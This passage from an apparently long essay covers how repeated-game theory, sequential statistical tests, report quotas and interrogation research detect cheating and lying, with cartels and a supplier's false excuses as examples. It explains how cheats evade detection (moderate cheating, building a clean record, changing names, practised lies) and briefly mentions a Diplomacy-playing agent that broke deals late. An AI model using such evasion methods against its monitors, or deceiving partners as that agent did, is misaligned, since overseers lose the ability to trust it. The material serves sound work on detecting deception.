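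The test can still deter cheating because a mismatch costs the cheat all the later profits from the agreement. Let m be a firm's profit in a round when both keep to the agreed price, n its profit when they compete, and d its profit in a round when it secretly undercuts the other. Let h be the probability that reports match when both firms are honest, and c the highest probability a cheat can achieve. Undercutting once doesn't pay if

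(d − m)/(m − n) ≤ δ(h − c)/(1 − δh).

With h = 0.856, c = 0.705 and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.60. A firm will therefore keep its word if the extra profit from one round of undercutting is less than 60% of what the agreement adds to its profit each round. A firm that cheats every round has a 3% chance of getting through ten rounds without a mismatch.

An honest pair has only a 21% chance of getting through the same ten rounds, so the firms lose much of the extra profit from the agreement. On average they keep a fraction (1 − δ)/(1 − δh) of it, or about 44% here. If ρ were 0.99, honest reports would match 95.5% of the time and the firms would keep 71%. The firms can collude almost perfectly only if their sales are almost perfectly correlated when prices are equal.

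### What the talk adds

These calculations don't show that the firms need to talk, since they might do as well by each watching its own sales. Awaya and Krishna therefore also put a limit on what players can achieve in silence. In the 2019 version, η measures how much any one player's action can change the probabilities of what the others observe. If a player cheats in every round, then after t rounds the others' private records have a probability distribution that differs by at most tη from the one they would otherwise have. When η is small, it takes a long time for the others' behavior to change much, and a patient cheat discounts punishments that far ahead. The total loss from punishment is at most

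2η × δ²/(1 − δ) × (the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign).

Without communication, no equilibrium can leave a player with more than this to gain from cheating permanently.

The paper gives an example in which η is zero. Two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other −1. Each player privately sees one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever the players do. When both cooperate, the players' signals match except with a small probability 2ε. Otherwise they match only half the time. A player's own signal reveals nothing about the other's action, so without talk both players defect in every round, however patient they are. If they announce their signals after each round and stop cooperating at the first mismatch, each can earn nearly 2, as long as δ is above 1/2 and ε is small enough.

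The result holds even when players have some information. In another example, players have three possible signals, η is 0.02, and honest players' signals differ 2% of the time. With δ = 0.8, an equilibrium without talk that treats both players equally gives each at most 0.768 a round, while one with talk gives each 1.887. The newer bound is much tighter than the one in the 2016 paper. For two price-setting firms with poor monitoring and a particular linear demand, the older bound allowed firms that don't talk to capture up to about 44% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The newer bound lowers that limit to about 1%.

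Cheap talk can therefore support cooperation that the players could not sustain without communicating, even when either of them would gain by cheating unnoticed. It works here because a firm that has kept to the agreed price wants its report to match its rival's, and its own true sales are its best guide to what the rival will report. B had no such reason to be truthful when it blamed an outage for a missed delivery, because it wanted A to believe the excuse whether or not it was true.

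The bound applies to players with a given degree of patience. As δ approaches 1, the factor δ²/(1 − δ) grows without limit, so for any positive η the bound eventually becomes too loose to rule anything out. Sugaya (2012) showed that very patient players can generally cooperate under private monitoring without cheap talk. His result is a *folk theorem*, a proof that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. The theorem doesn't cover the example with η = 0, which violates one of its conditions.

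Earlier work had shown that talk is sufficient for cooperation among patient players. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Kandori and Matsushima in the same year proved folk theorems for players who publicly announce their private signals. Compte also pointed out that players need a reason to announce truthfully, and that providing one can waste some of the gains from cooperation when signals are imperfect. He reduced the waste by delaying the announcements. According to Awaya and Krishna, the conditions in both papers can hold only if there are at least three players. Like Awaya and Krishna, Aoyagi (2002) assumed that signals are more closely correlated when players cooperate, and had firms report only whether their sales were above or below a threshold. Awaya and Krishna's contribution was to show that, for a given degree of patience,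 players in some settings cannot cooperate as well without talking.

### How strict the comparison should be

Ending the agreement after any mismatch becomes impractical in larger groups. Suppose each player's signal about some common event is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others'. Two players' signals match 90.5% of the time, but ten players' signals all match only 60% of the time, so even an honest group of ten would soon stop cooperating.

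A strict test can also give honest players a reason to lie. In one of Awaya and Krishna's examples, signals can be 1, 2 or 3, and 2 is rare. A player who sees 2 knows that the other player has a 40% chance of having seen 1, a 40% chance of having seen 3, and a 20% chance of having seen 2. If any mismatch between their reports ends cooperation, that player does better by reporting 1 or 3 than by telling the truth.

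Awaya and Krishna solve both problems with a score that depends on how far apart the reports are. A small discrepancy slightly raises the probability of punishment, while the largest one makes it certain. They choose the scores so that telling the truth is always the best policy for a player who has cooperated. The effect on detection is visible in the three-signal example with payoffs of 0.768 and 1.887:

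| Rule for comparing reports | False alarm rate per round | Detection power per round | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish any mismatch | 2.0% | 64.7% | 1.85 |
| Punish according to the size of the mismatch | 1.5% | 17.2% | 1.89 |

The score is much worse at catching cheats because a cheat can always report the middle signal, which is never more than one step from the truth, just as a cheat could evade detection by always saying "low". But a 17.2% detection rate is just enough to deter cheating with these payoffs, so the players never have to rely on catching anyone, and they benefit from fewer false alarms. A monitor that expects some agents to cheat anyway might prefer the stricter rule.

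No rule for comparing reports can detect cheating that leaves the reports looking normal. Awaya and Krishna show this by reversing their two-signal example, so that the signals are closely correlated only when both players defect. A player who is supposed to cooperate can now defect and toss a coin to choose which signal to report. That report and the other player's signal together have exactly the same distribution as if the player had cooperated and told the truth. As a result, both players defect in every round even when they can talk. Comparing reports works only if cheating makes it harder to predict what an honest partner will say, so whoever designs the test has to know that it does in that setting.

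### What real cartels did

Cartels, groups of firms that illegally fix prices, have often exchanged sales reports, and the European Commission's decisions against them describe how. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) lists monthly reports in the cartels for lysine (an animal feed additive), citric acid and zinc phosphate, and weekly ones in the vitamin cartels. The citric acid producers had to report their tonnage in each region to the office of their trade association's president by the seventh of every month. The office then telephoned each member with every firm's figures.

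These firms also had other ways to check what they told each other. In many of the cases, reliable figures became available after about a year. The citric acid producers had auditors check their reports. The copper plumbing tube cartel used import statistics, which gave good information about countries such as Belgium that had only one national producer. The cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives, used Japanese export figures for the same purpose.

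The evidence on the lysine cartel's audits is less straightforward. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) states that AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, audited the cartel's sales figures, and cites earlier research by Marshall and Marx. Spector quotes a sentence from the Commission's lysine decision about annual audits by Swiss accountants, but it refers to the citric acid sales of ADM, an American company in both cartels. Firms may also conceal sales from auditors, as Spector notes, citing Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), and the Japanese lysine producer Ajinomoto did hide some of its sales.

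Spector argues that the prospect of a later check makes false early reports much easier to deter than secret discounts. Once the true sales figures are public, they expose any false report with certainty, so the threat of a price war after a lie never harms an honest firm. A secret discount, however, can look like a shift in demand, so firms that punish every suspicious shift will sometimes start a price war when no one has cheated. In his model, truthful early reports let firms correct an unexpected change in market shares before it leads to a price war.

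The cartels behaved more like the firms in Spector's model than like those in the 2016 model, which stop colluding after one mismatch. In the citric acid and vitamin cartels, members expected a firm that was selling too much to slow down before the end of the year, and the zinc phosphate producers assigned customers to members that had sold too little. The cartels were more lenient than even Spector's model, since they didn't treat a firm that failed to cut back immediately as having broken the agreement. These cases show that firms found frequent reports useful for monitoring one another. They are much weaker evidence that firms can collude using reports that nobody can ever check, and they include only cartels that the authorities discovered.

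### Why a contradiction does not identify the liar

In the 2016 model, a mismatch ends the agreement for both firms, without identifying which one caused it. Neither firm may have lied, since two honest firms contradict each other once in seven rounds. In the very noisy case, even a firm that cut its price does best to report its sales truthfully, so a mismatch is evidence of a secret discount but not of a false statement.

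A longer record may not settle the question either. Suppose firm A reports honestly, while firm B ignores its sales and tosses a coin to decide what to report. The pairs "high, high", "high, low", "low, high" and "low, low" each occur a quarter of the time. The frequencies would be the same if B were honest and A tossed the coin. Someone who saw only the reports could eventually conclude that one firm was unreliable, but could never tell which.

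A third firm's reports can help show who lied. Suppose the sales of any two of firms A, B and C have a correlation of 0.9. If B chooses its reports by coin toss, A and C still agree 85.6% of the time, while each agrees with B only half the time. Given enough rounds, a listener can identify B from this difference. In a single round, the listener could accuse whichever firm disagreed with the other two. The listener would then accuse B in 42.8% of rounds and each honest firm in 7.2%, so about three accusations in four would be correct. But if all three firms were honest, the listener would still accuse one of them in 21.5% of rounds.

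### How many witnesses are enough?

The problem is easier when witnesses see clearly. *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 1996) studies groups in which only some players see what a given player does, and those observers can announce it publicly. Each observer sees the action perfectly, as Aoyagi (2005) notes. The paper's main result is that if each player has at least two observers, then as players become very patient, they can achieve any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself, just as they could if everyone saw everything.

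Suppose only C sees whether B cheated. If C accuses B and B denies it, the others can't tell who is lying. C could accuse B falsely to damage it, or keep quiet about cheating in return for a favor. If D also sees B's action, the others can compare C's and D's reports. Since both observers see perfectly, a disagreement proves that one of them lied. The group still doesn't know which, but it can punish both, so an observer who expects the other to tell the truth has a reason to do the same. This fails if C and D agree on a false story.

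Punishing both observers when their reports conflict also works poorly if observers make mistakes. If each has an independent 5% chance of misreading what B did, two honest observers will contradict each other, and be punished, in 9.5% of rounds. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's theorem avoids this problem by assuming perfect observation. Kandori and Matsushima allow for noisy signals but need other conditions, including that for any two suspects, the remaining players' signals can distinguish cheating by one from cheating by the other, so their approach needs at least three players.

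### Assigning blame from a public record

An observer can sometimes identify the culprit even when there are only two suspects. In *Identifying the Deviator*, Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) consider players who are supposed to make random choices according to known rules. Everyone can see the choices, and if the players follow the rules, the sequence of choices will almost certainly fall within a target set. If it doesn't, a *blame function* names one player as the deviator, using only the record of choices.

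In the simplest case, Alice and Bob take turns reporting the results of fair coin tosses, and the target is that heads make up half of all the results in the long run. If they don't, the observer can check Alice's and Bob's results separately to see whose are biased.

A more difficult version uses the tosses to move a marker along a line. The marker starts at 10 and moves one step to the right for heads and one to the left for tails. If both players toss fair coins, it will eventually reach 0 with probability 1. If it never does, the deviator may have chosen heads whenever the marker got too close to 0 and tails at other times, so that its overall share of heads looks normal.

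The blame function detects this from how each player's moves change the square of the marker's position. From position s, a fair toss leads to (s + 1)² or (s − 1)² with equal probability, which average s² + 1, so an honest player's moves raise the square by 1 on average. A deviator avoiding a visible bias towards heads must keep the marker fairly close to 0 without touching it, so its moves must offset the increases caused by the honest player. The observer first checks each player for bias towards heads, then checks whether each player's moves raise the square by 1 on average. With an infinite record, the method identifies the deviator with probability 1, whatever strategy it used.

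Alon and colleagues prove that some blame function works for every target of this kind. If n honest players would miss the target with probability less than ε, and at most one player deviates, the probability of blaming an innocent player is at most

2√((n − 1)ε).

For two players, the limit is 20% when ε = 0.01 and 2% when ε = 0.0001. If honest players are certain to reach the target, the observer can reduce the probability of a wrong accusation to zero.

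This is consistent with the example of the two firms' sales reports. Alice and Bob each toss their own coin, and everything that links their choices is in the public record. The firms' honest reports match because both depend on the state of demand, which the observer cannot see. When the reports stop matching, the observer can't tell from the record which firm lied. The theorem also assumes that only one player deviates, and its proof for the general case doesn't provide a method for finding the blame function.

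### Deterring a cheat without identifying it

A group may be able to sustain cooperation without identifying who cheated, though competition authorities have generally assumed otherwise. They are suspicious when rivals exchange individual sales figures but usually allow a trade association to publish the industry's total, because they reason that firms can't collude if they can't tell which of them cut its price. The Japan Fair Trade Commission made an exception for titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, because the industry had only two firms and each could subtract its own sales from the total to work out the other's.

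*Information exchange in cartels* challenges this assumption. As in the 2016 model, firms set prices secretly and see only their own noisy sales, but now a third party publishes accurate total sales. Each firm's sales vary as customers move between firms, while the total is usually much steadier. If a firm undercuts the agreed price, the total will probably rise, so the firms can treat an unusually high total as a sign of cheating and all stop cooperating. Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which profits are low without information exchange but close to the monopoly level once the total is public. The total doesn't show who cheated, but each firm keeps to the agreed price because it would suffer along with the others if the agreement collapsed.

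The copper plumbing tube cartel first exchanged individual sales figures, then switched to totals only, which it obtained through the World Bureau of Metal Statistics. Awaya (2019), in *Collusion and Information Exchange*, argues that either kind of exchange can raise profits above what firms could earn if they saw only their own sales. But the model assumes that the published total is accurate, perhaps because an auditor has checked the underlying figures. If the total were just the sum of the firms' unchecked reports, a firm that had cut its price could understate its sales and bring the total back to normal.

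## How many rounds does it take to tell false excuses from bad luck?

If A can't check B's excuses against another customer's report, it has to rely on how often B makes them. In the delivery example, where an honest B claims an outage in 10% of rounds and a cheating B in 20%, three rounds were far too few to tell the two apart. The number of rounds A needs depends on how much evidence each round provides and how many honest suppliers A is willing to accuse.

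### Adding up the evidence

Each claim doubles the odds that B is cheating, and each delivery multiplies them by 8/9. The product of these factors over all rounds is the likelihood ratio of the whole record. It is easier to add their natural logarithms, which measure evidence in units called *nats*. A claim adds 0.693 and a delivery subtracts 0.118, so if B is cheating, the total rises on average by

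0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044 nats per round.

If B is honest, the total falls by about 0.037 per round. In a *sequential test*, A updates the total after every round and accuses B once it passes a threshold. If A waits until the record is 100 times as likely under cheating as under honesty, the threshold is ln 100, or about 4.605. A cheating B reaches it after about 4.605/0.0444 ≈ 104 rounds on average. The true average is slightly higher because the last claim usually takes the total past the threshold. At the threshold, even starting odds that B is cheating become 100 to 1, and a starting suspicion of 20% becomes odds of 25 to 1, or about 96%.

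Abraham Wald developed this method in the 1940s, and his main paper on it is *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His version also has a lower threshold, at which the observer stops and accepts the innocent explanation. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test between two specific hypotheses with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. For error rates of 1% each, A would need about 265 rounds if it fixed the number in advance. With Wald's two thresholds, it would need a little over 100 on average if B is cheating and about 125 if B is honest. But if A cleared B for good, B could start cheating afterwards, so in a continuing relationship A does better to keep only the upper threshold.

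A moderate cheat is much harder to catch than a greedy one. If B claims an outage in 12% of rounds, each round gives A 0.0021 nats of evidence, and A needs about 2,190 rounds. With weekly deliveries, A would catch the greedy cheat in two years and the moderate one in 42. Before being caught, the moderate cheat would have made about 44 false claims, compared with 10 for the greedy one.

### Checking after every round

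Suppose A instead runs an ordinary significance test every round and accuses B whenever an honest supplier would have had less than a 5% chance of making at least as many claims. A would accuse B after two claims in the first three rounds, three in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 20. An honest supplier has less than a 5% chance of meeting each condition, but a 9.1% chance of meeting at least one. This probability rises as A keeps checking, and if the relationship never ends, A is certain to accuse an honest supplier eventually.

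The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem. When B is honest, the average factor by which a round multiplies it is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

The ratio therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games without borrowing. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, since a higher chance would mean winning money on average. This is *Ville's inequality*, from 1939. So if A accuses B only when the ratio reaches 100, the false alarm rate is at most 1%, however long the relationship lasts and whenever A decides to stop. Statisticians call a test with this property *anytime-valid*.

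The table shows what a lower false alarm rate costs in time, assuming that A knows how often a cheat would claim an outage.

| Accuse when the ratio reaches | False alarm rate, over any number of rounds | Rounds to catch a cheat claiming 20% | Claiming 15% | Claiming 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 10% | 52 | 188 | 1,095 |
| 100 | at most 1% | 104 | 376 | 2,190 |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | 156 | 565 | 3,286 |

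Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold delays the accusation by 52 rounds if the cheat is greedy, but by more than 1,000 if it is moderate.

### When A doesn't know how B cheats

A usually won't know the cheat's rate, and a wrong guess can make A miss the cheating. If A tests for a cheat that claims outages in 20% of rounds, but B claims them in 12%, the total falls by about 0.02 nats per round on average. A would probably never accuse B, and would become more and more confident that B was honest. The total also falls on average for any other cheat that claims outages in less than about 14.5% of rounds.

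Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, offer a test that estimates the cheat's rate as it goes along. In their model, players agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, and everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities behind them. After each round, the others multiply their running evidence against a player by

(estimated probability of the action taken) / (agreed probability of that action).

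If the player has taken an action n times in the t earlier rounds and has K actions to choose from, the estimate is (n + 1)/(t + K). Because the estimate uses only earlier rounds, the factor still averages 1 for a player who keeps to the agreement, and Ville's inequality applies. Once the evidence against anyone reaches N/γ, where N is the number of players and γ is the false alarm rate they accept, everyone switches permanently to a punishment.

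With this strategy, the probability that the players ever start a wrongful punishment is at most γ, and each receives at least a fraction 1 − γ of the agreed payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players are patient enough, nobody can gain more than ε + γ by deviating, where ε is the size of deviation the players tolerate. These results require everyone to know the agreed probabilities exactly and to see the same actions. The limit on gains also applies only to a player who deviates in the same way every round.

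*Test-then-Punish* is about actions rather than statements, although one of its motivating examples is auditing financial reports. To use the method on excuses, A can treat "claims an outage" and "delivers" as the two possible actions and 10% as the agreed probability of a claim. The limit on false alarms still applies, because it only requires honest claims to arrive independently at a known rate. The deterrence result doesn't automatically apply, because B's gain from a false excuse depends on how A responds to it, and an honest B can't choose how often its equipment fails.

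A also needs more rounds when it has to learn the cheat's rate. If exactly 20% of rounds include a claim, the evidence reaches 100 after about 160 rounds instead of 104. At 12%, it takes about 4,300 rounds instead of 2,190. The paper's upper bound on the average detection time is much looser because it has to hold in every game. With γ at 1% and a deviation of 10 percentage points, the bound's first term alone is about 4,600 rounds.

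Capitaine and colleagues also propose a version that can deter any pattern of deviation, including one that changes over time. The players divide the game into blocks of equal length, compare each player's frequencies in a block with the agreed ones, and then forget that block. But every block could raise a false alarm, so honest players who randomise are certain to punish one another eventually. The researchers show that this happens late enough to have little effect on payoffs, but only if the blocks are long and the players extremely patient. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 10% of the payoff range, their formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds.

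### Limiting the number of excuses

A can ration B's excuses instead of judging them. Townsend (1982) applied this to insurance by limiting how often a person with a variable income could claim a bad period. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, generalised it to any group decision that depends on what people privately want. They combine many copies of the same decision and require each person to make each type of report as often as they would if everyone were honest. In 100 rounds of deliveries, B would have to report exactly ten outages.

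Suppose B must deliver whenever it doesn't claim an outage, even if that means buying the goods from a rival at a high price. If its equipment fails on Monday but works on Tuesday, B could use its excuse on Tuesday, sell Tuesday's goods elsewhere and buy replacements for Monday. A gets one delivery either way. If B gained from this swap, a rule that excuses real outages would be inefficient, because a different rule could make B better off without hurting A. So if the rule is efficient, B does best to save its excuses for real outages. Jackson and Sonnenschein's proof extends this argument to rearrangements across any number of rounds.

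Even an honest B must sometimes misreport to meet an exact quota. If the quota is ten outages, B has to hide three when it has 13 and invent three when it has seven. On average, B has to misreport about 2.4 rounds in 100, but only 24 in 10,000. In the 2005 version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

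*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one detail of the theorem. With three or more possible reports, a person may prefer two lies that hurt them a little to one that hurts them a lot, and so lie more often than the quota requires. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The correction makes no difference when there are only two possible reports, as with B's outages.

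A can avoid forcing B to invent outages by setting only an upper limit, but about 42% of honest suppliers would exceed a limit of ten outages in 100 rounds. Setting the limit two standard deviations above the honest average reduces this to about 2%, but leaves dishonest suppliers room to make false claims.

| Rounds | Expected real outages | Limit | Room for false claims | False claims per 100 rounds |
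|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 119 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 60 | 0.6 |

The number of false claims the limit allows grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the cheat's gain per round shrinks. Unlike the sequential test, the limit doesn't require A to guess how B might cheat or decide whether B is a liar. Mistakes also do less harm, since an unlucky honest supplier has an excuse rejected but keeps the relationship.

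But a limit over a long period does little to stop an impatient cheat. B could claim an outage in each of the first 1,060 rounds and deliver from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff 1,060 rounds away is worth almost nothing today, so B would hardly care that it had used up its excuses. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that when decisions are made in sequence, discounting determines how many a quota can usefully combine. Against an impatient B, A has to use short periods and accept the larger share of false claims that they allow.

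Limits also don't show which claims are true. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study lies that leave the frequency of every message unchanged.

### When bad luck comes in runs

The calculations so far assume that an outage in one round doesn't affect the chance of an outage in the next. If a breakdown often lasts several rounds, an honest supplier's number of claims varies more. With a correlation of 0.5 between one round and the next, the standard deviation over a long period is about 1.7 times as large. A limit set two standard deviations above the average would leave room for about 10 false claims in 100 rounds instead of six. A sequential test that treats rounds as independent would also flag too many honest suppliers, because it counts each round of a long breakdown as new evidence.

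Persistence creates another problem when several agents make reports, because one agent can use another's past reports to predict the other's next one. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) illustrates this with two firms that share a market. Each period they tell each other their costs, and the firm that reports the lower cost makes the sale. Firm 1's cost is low or high, and firm 2's is medium or very high, so firm 2 should make the sale only when its cost is medium and firm 1's is high. If each firm's two costs are equally likely in the long run, that happens a quarter of the time.

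Now suppose a firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. Firm 2 can ignore its own cost and report "medium" whenever firm 1 reported "high" in the previous period. It still reports "medium" half the time, so it meets its quota, but it makes the sale in 45% of periods instead of 25%. This can raise its profit even though some of these sales come when its cost is very high.

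Escobar and Toikka solve this by checking more detailed frequencies. For each combination of both firms' previous reports and firm 1's current report, they compare how often firm 2 reports each cost with how often an honest firm would. If firm 2 pretends to have a medium cost only when firm 1's cost is likely to be high, its reports follow firm 1's too closely and fail the test. A truthful firm passes with high probability, whatever the other firm does. The test works only if everyone knows how likely each cost is to follow another and the two firms' costs change independently.

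When a firm fails, the mechanism ignores its later reports and replaces them with random ones that follow the honest pattern, instead of punishing the firm with a price war. In the delivery example, A would stop listening to B's excuses and draw lots to decide when to let B off a delivery.

### Unknown rates, late starts and new names

These methods all require A to know what an honest supplier's claims would look like. Suppose A knows only that real outages occur in 8% to 12% of rounds. To avoid accusing an honest supplier with unreliable equipment, it has to test B against the 12% rate. It then needs about 178 rounds, instead of 104, to catch a cheat that claims outages in 20% of rounds. If B's equipment really fails in 10% of rounds, B can claim outages in 12% forever without looking dishonest. The problem gets worse if the honest rate drifts, because ageing equipment can produce the same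 rise in claims as new cheating, and A's old records don't help it tell the two apart.

B can also build up a good record before it starts cheating. After 500 honest rounds, the total evidence against it averages about −18 nats. If B then starts claiming outages in 20% of rounds, A needs about 517 more rounds to reach the threshold. Capitaine and colleagues acknowledge that their anytime-valid test has the same weakness. A could reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, which would bring the delay back to roughly 104 rounds at most. But each reset would give an honest supplier another chance to reach the threshold by bad luck, and eventually it would.

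Neither version helps if the relationship has a known end and B starts cheating 50 rounds before it. The deal-breaking player in the Diplomacy study also broke most of its deals late in the game.

An agent that can change its name can leave its record behind at any time. If a cheat claiming 20% reappears as a new supplier every 50 rounds, each record contains only about 2.2 nats of evidence on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9. A could accuse newcomers at a ratio of 9 instead of 100, but it might then accuse up to 11% of honest newcomers. A would do better to link the records if it can find out that they belong to the same supplier.

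### Why late detection deters so little

A slow test may not deter B, even if A is certain to catch B eventually. Susan and Roberto, the partners in the joint enterprise, needed a discount factor of only 1/2 because each saw at once if the other slacked. In *Test-then-Punish*, the equivalent condition applies to the discount factor raised to the power of the average detection time. Without the small allowance for false alarms, Susan and Roberto would need a discount factor of at least 0.993 if detection took 104 rounds, and 0.9997 if it took 2,190.

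At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss that begins after 104 rounds still counts for about 35% of its full value, but one that begins after 2,190 rounds counts for less than a billionth. Even though A will sometimes catch the moderate cheat much sooner than average, the threat has almost no effect on the cheat's choice. This cheat makes only a fifth as many false claims per round as the greedy one, so A loses less each round by failing to deter it.

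## Do liars contradict themselves when questioned again?

Counting excuses is slow because A learns little from each one. A may learn more from a single excuse by asking about it twice. If B's equipment really failed, B can check its repair log before answering again, but if B invented the outage, it has to remember what it said. Police officers question suspects more than once for the same reason. In *Communication with forgetful liars*, Jehiel (2021) works out what repeated questioning would achieve if liars forgot their lies and honest people always remembered what they had said.

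### Guessing one's own lie

Jehiel's 2019 working paper describes the model in terms of a suspect and an investigator. The suspect's true situation is a number s between 0 (fully guilty) and 1 (completely innocent), which only he knows. The investigator asks him about it twice and then estimates s, and the suspect wants that estimate to be as high as possible. By the second time, a suspect who told the truth remembers doing so, while one who lied still knows the truth but has forgotten the lie.

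A liar has to guess what he said the first time. Jehiel assumes that the liar knows what lies people tell in general, but not which lie goes with which level of guilt, and that he believes his own first answer was typical. If his two answers unexpectedly differ, the investigator's estimate is 0. Lying also slightly lowers a suspect's payoff, so a suspect with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth.

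Suppose s is 0, 0.6 or 1 with equal probability. In one equilibrium, suspects answer like this:

| True level | First answer | Second answer | Investigator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the suspects who say "1" are fully guilty, so the investigator's estimate for them is 0.5, and a suspect at 0.6 does better by telling the truth. The fully guilty suspect would like to claim 0.6 too. But by the second interview he would have forgotten that claim and would know only that liars say "1". He would then say "1", contradicting his first answer, and the estimate would drop to 0. He does better by saying "1" from the start, because he can repeat that answer without remembering it.

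Nobody contradicts himself in this equilibrium, so the second interview catches no liars, but it is still useful because the risk of a mismatch stops guilty suspects from claiming 0.6. If liars had perfect memories, they would all make whichever claim benefited them most, and the investigator would learn nothing and estimate 0.53 for everybody. With only three levels, forgetting may not help the investigator much. It reduces the average squared error from 0.169 to 0.167. The same game has another equilibrium in which the common lie is 0.6 and the error is only 0.06.

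### When the truth comes out

Jehiel proves that if every suspect simply wants a high estimate and nobody randomises, at most one lie survives. Call it sₕ. Suspects up to some cutoff sₗ tell this lie and the others tell the truth. After hearing sₕ twice, the investigator's estimate is the average level of everyone who says it:

a = E(s | s ≤ sₗ or s = sₕ)

The estimate a must be at least sₗ, because otherwise suspects at the cutoff would do better to tell the truth. It must also be no higher than the next level up, because otherwise suspects at that level would lie too.

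When there are many levels, suspects gain very little by lying. Suppose there are 101 equally likely levels (0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1) and the common lie is 1. Only suspects at 0.12 or below lie, and the investigator estimates their level at about 0.127. With 1,001 levels, the estimate falls to 0.043. As the levels become finer, the investigator's average error approaches zero, as long as no level is much more likely than the others.

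The completely innocent suspect is the one who suffers. With 101 levels, 13 of the 14 types of suspect who claim complete innocence are lying, so the investigator treats him as almost entirely guilty. The investigator can't solve this by promising to believe anyone who says "1" twice, because then everybody could say it. The average error is small only because completely innocent suspects are rare. If half of all suspects were completely innocent and the rest were spread evenly over the other levels, everyone below about 0.73 would lie. B's outages are a more extreme case because there are only two possibilities. B can lie only by saying that the equipment failed, and it can repeat that without remembering anything.

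An equilibrium can contain several lies if suspects at different levels want different estimates. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and each suspect wants the investigator's estimate to be 0.2 above the truth. In one equilibrium, a suspect at 0 claims 0.2 and a suspect at 0.8 claims 1. Each forgets his lie but can work out which of the two suits him, so he tells the same one again. An equilibrium can also contain several lies if liars choose among them at random, but then they sometimes contradict themselves and get a lower estimate.

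The model's results also depend on suspects lying too rarely to know their own habits. A practised liar might know that it says 0.7 whenever the truth is 0.3, so it could work out a forgotten lie from the truth. Jehiel shows that the investigator may then learn nothing, however fine the levels are. For example, if every suspect with s below 1/2 claims 1 − s and the others tell the truth, the investigator's estimate is about 1/2 in every case. An agent that has spent months inventing excuses for the same customer is more like this practised liar than like a suspect in his first interrogation.

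### Asking for details

Even a forgetful suspect will probably remember that he claimed to be innocent. A variation on the model therefore assumes that liars remember how innocent they claimed to be but forget the details, which are two numbers that add up to s. The investigator asks for both numbers in a random order in the first interview, and for one of them, chosen at random, in the second. If nobody randomises, there is still at most one lie, and with many levels the investigator still learns nearly everything.

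This fails if the investigator always asks for the same detail in the second interview. A liar can then give 0 for that detail every time and adjust the other detail to fit his story. He can lie as freely as if he had a perfect memory. Similarly, if A always asks when the outage began, B can always say noon. A needs to vary its questions so that B can't prepare one answer for all of them.

### Do people forget their lies?

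Experiments with people cast doubt on both parts of Jehiel's assumption, that liars forget and that honest people don't. The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall proposed in 1999 that liars try to seem credible by repeating the same story, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and make ordinary memory errors. Under this *repeat versus reconstruct* hypothesis, liars may be at least as consistent as honest people.

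In an experiment published in 2002, people watched a staged violent incident and gave three interviews over 11 days. Half of them lied to protect the perpetrators. The researchers found no direct contradictions in the statements they analysed, although liars added more new details in later interviews. In a later study, 11-year-olds who had only imagined a magic show gave more consistent accounts a week apart than those who had seen it.

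*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants in four meta-analyses. Across repeated statements, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers by only 0.05 standard deviations. If consistency scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen liar would be less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 51% of the time. Within a single statement, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations (about 56% of the time) and came mainly from contradictions, which were rare. Liars' statements fitted independent evidence much less well than truth-tellers' statements did (1.38 standard deviations, or about 84% of the time).

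A liar may also have to give up one kind of consistency to keep another. For example, a suspect who changes his story to fit new evidence contradicts his earlier statement. The thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* therefore recommends considering all types of consistency together.

### Making it harder to repeat a story

In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) argue that many of these experiments made it easy for liars to repeat their stories. In Granhag and Strömwall's studies, participants knew they would be interviewed again, the first interview came immediately, and the questions concerned central parts of the event. Masip and colleagues had earlier designed an experiment to make repetition harder. In it, 24 people committed a mock crime and 24 others did a series of innocent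 tasks. The guilty participants could ask the experimenter about those tasks to prepare an alibi, and then everyone had to convince an interviewer that they had done the tasks.

The interviewer asked 16 questions, half of them about minor details such as the number of chairs in a room. The interviewer held a stopwatch and told participants that slow answers could indicate deception. A week later, participants had to answer the same questions again without warning. A statistical rule based on how many answers stayed the same classified 69% of participants correctly, compared with 54% for the interviewers.

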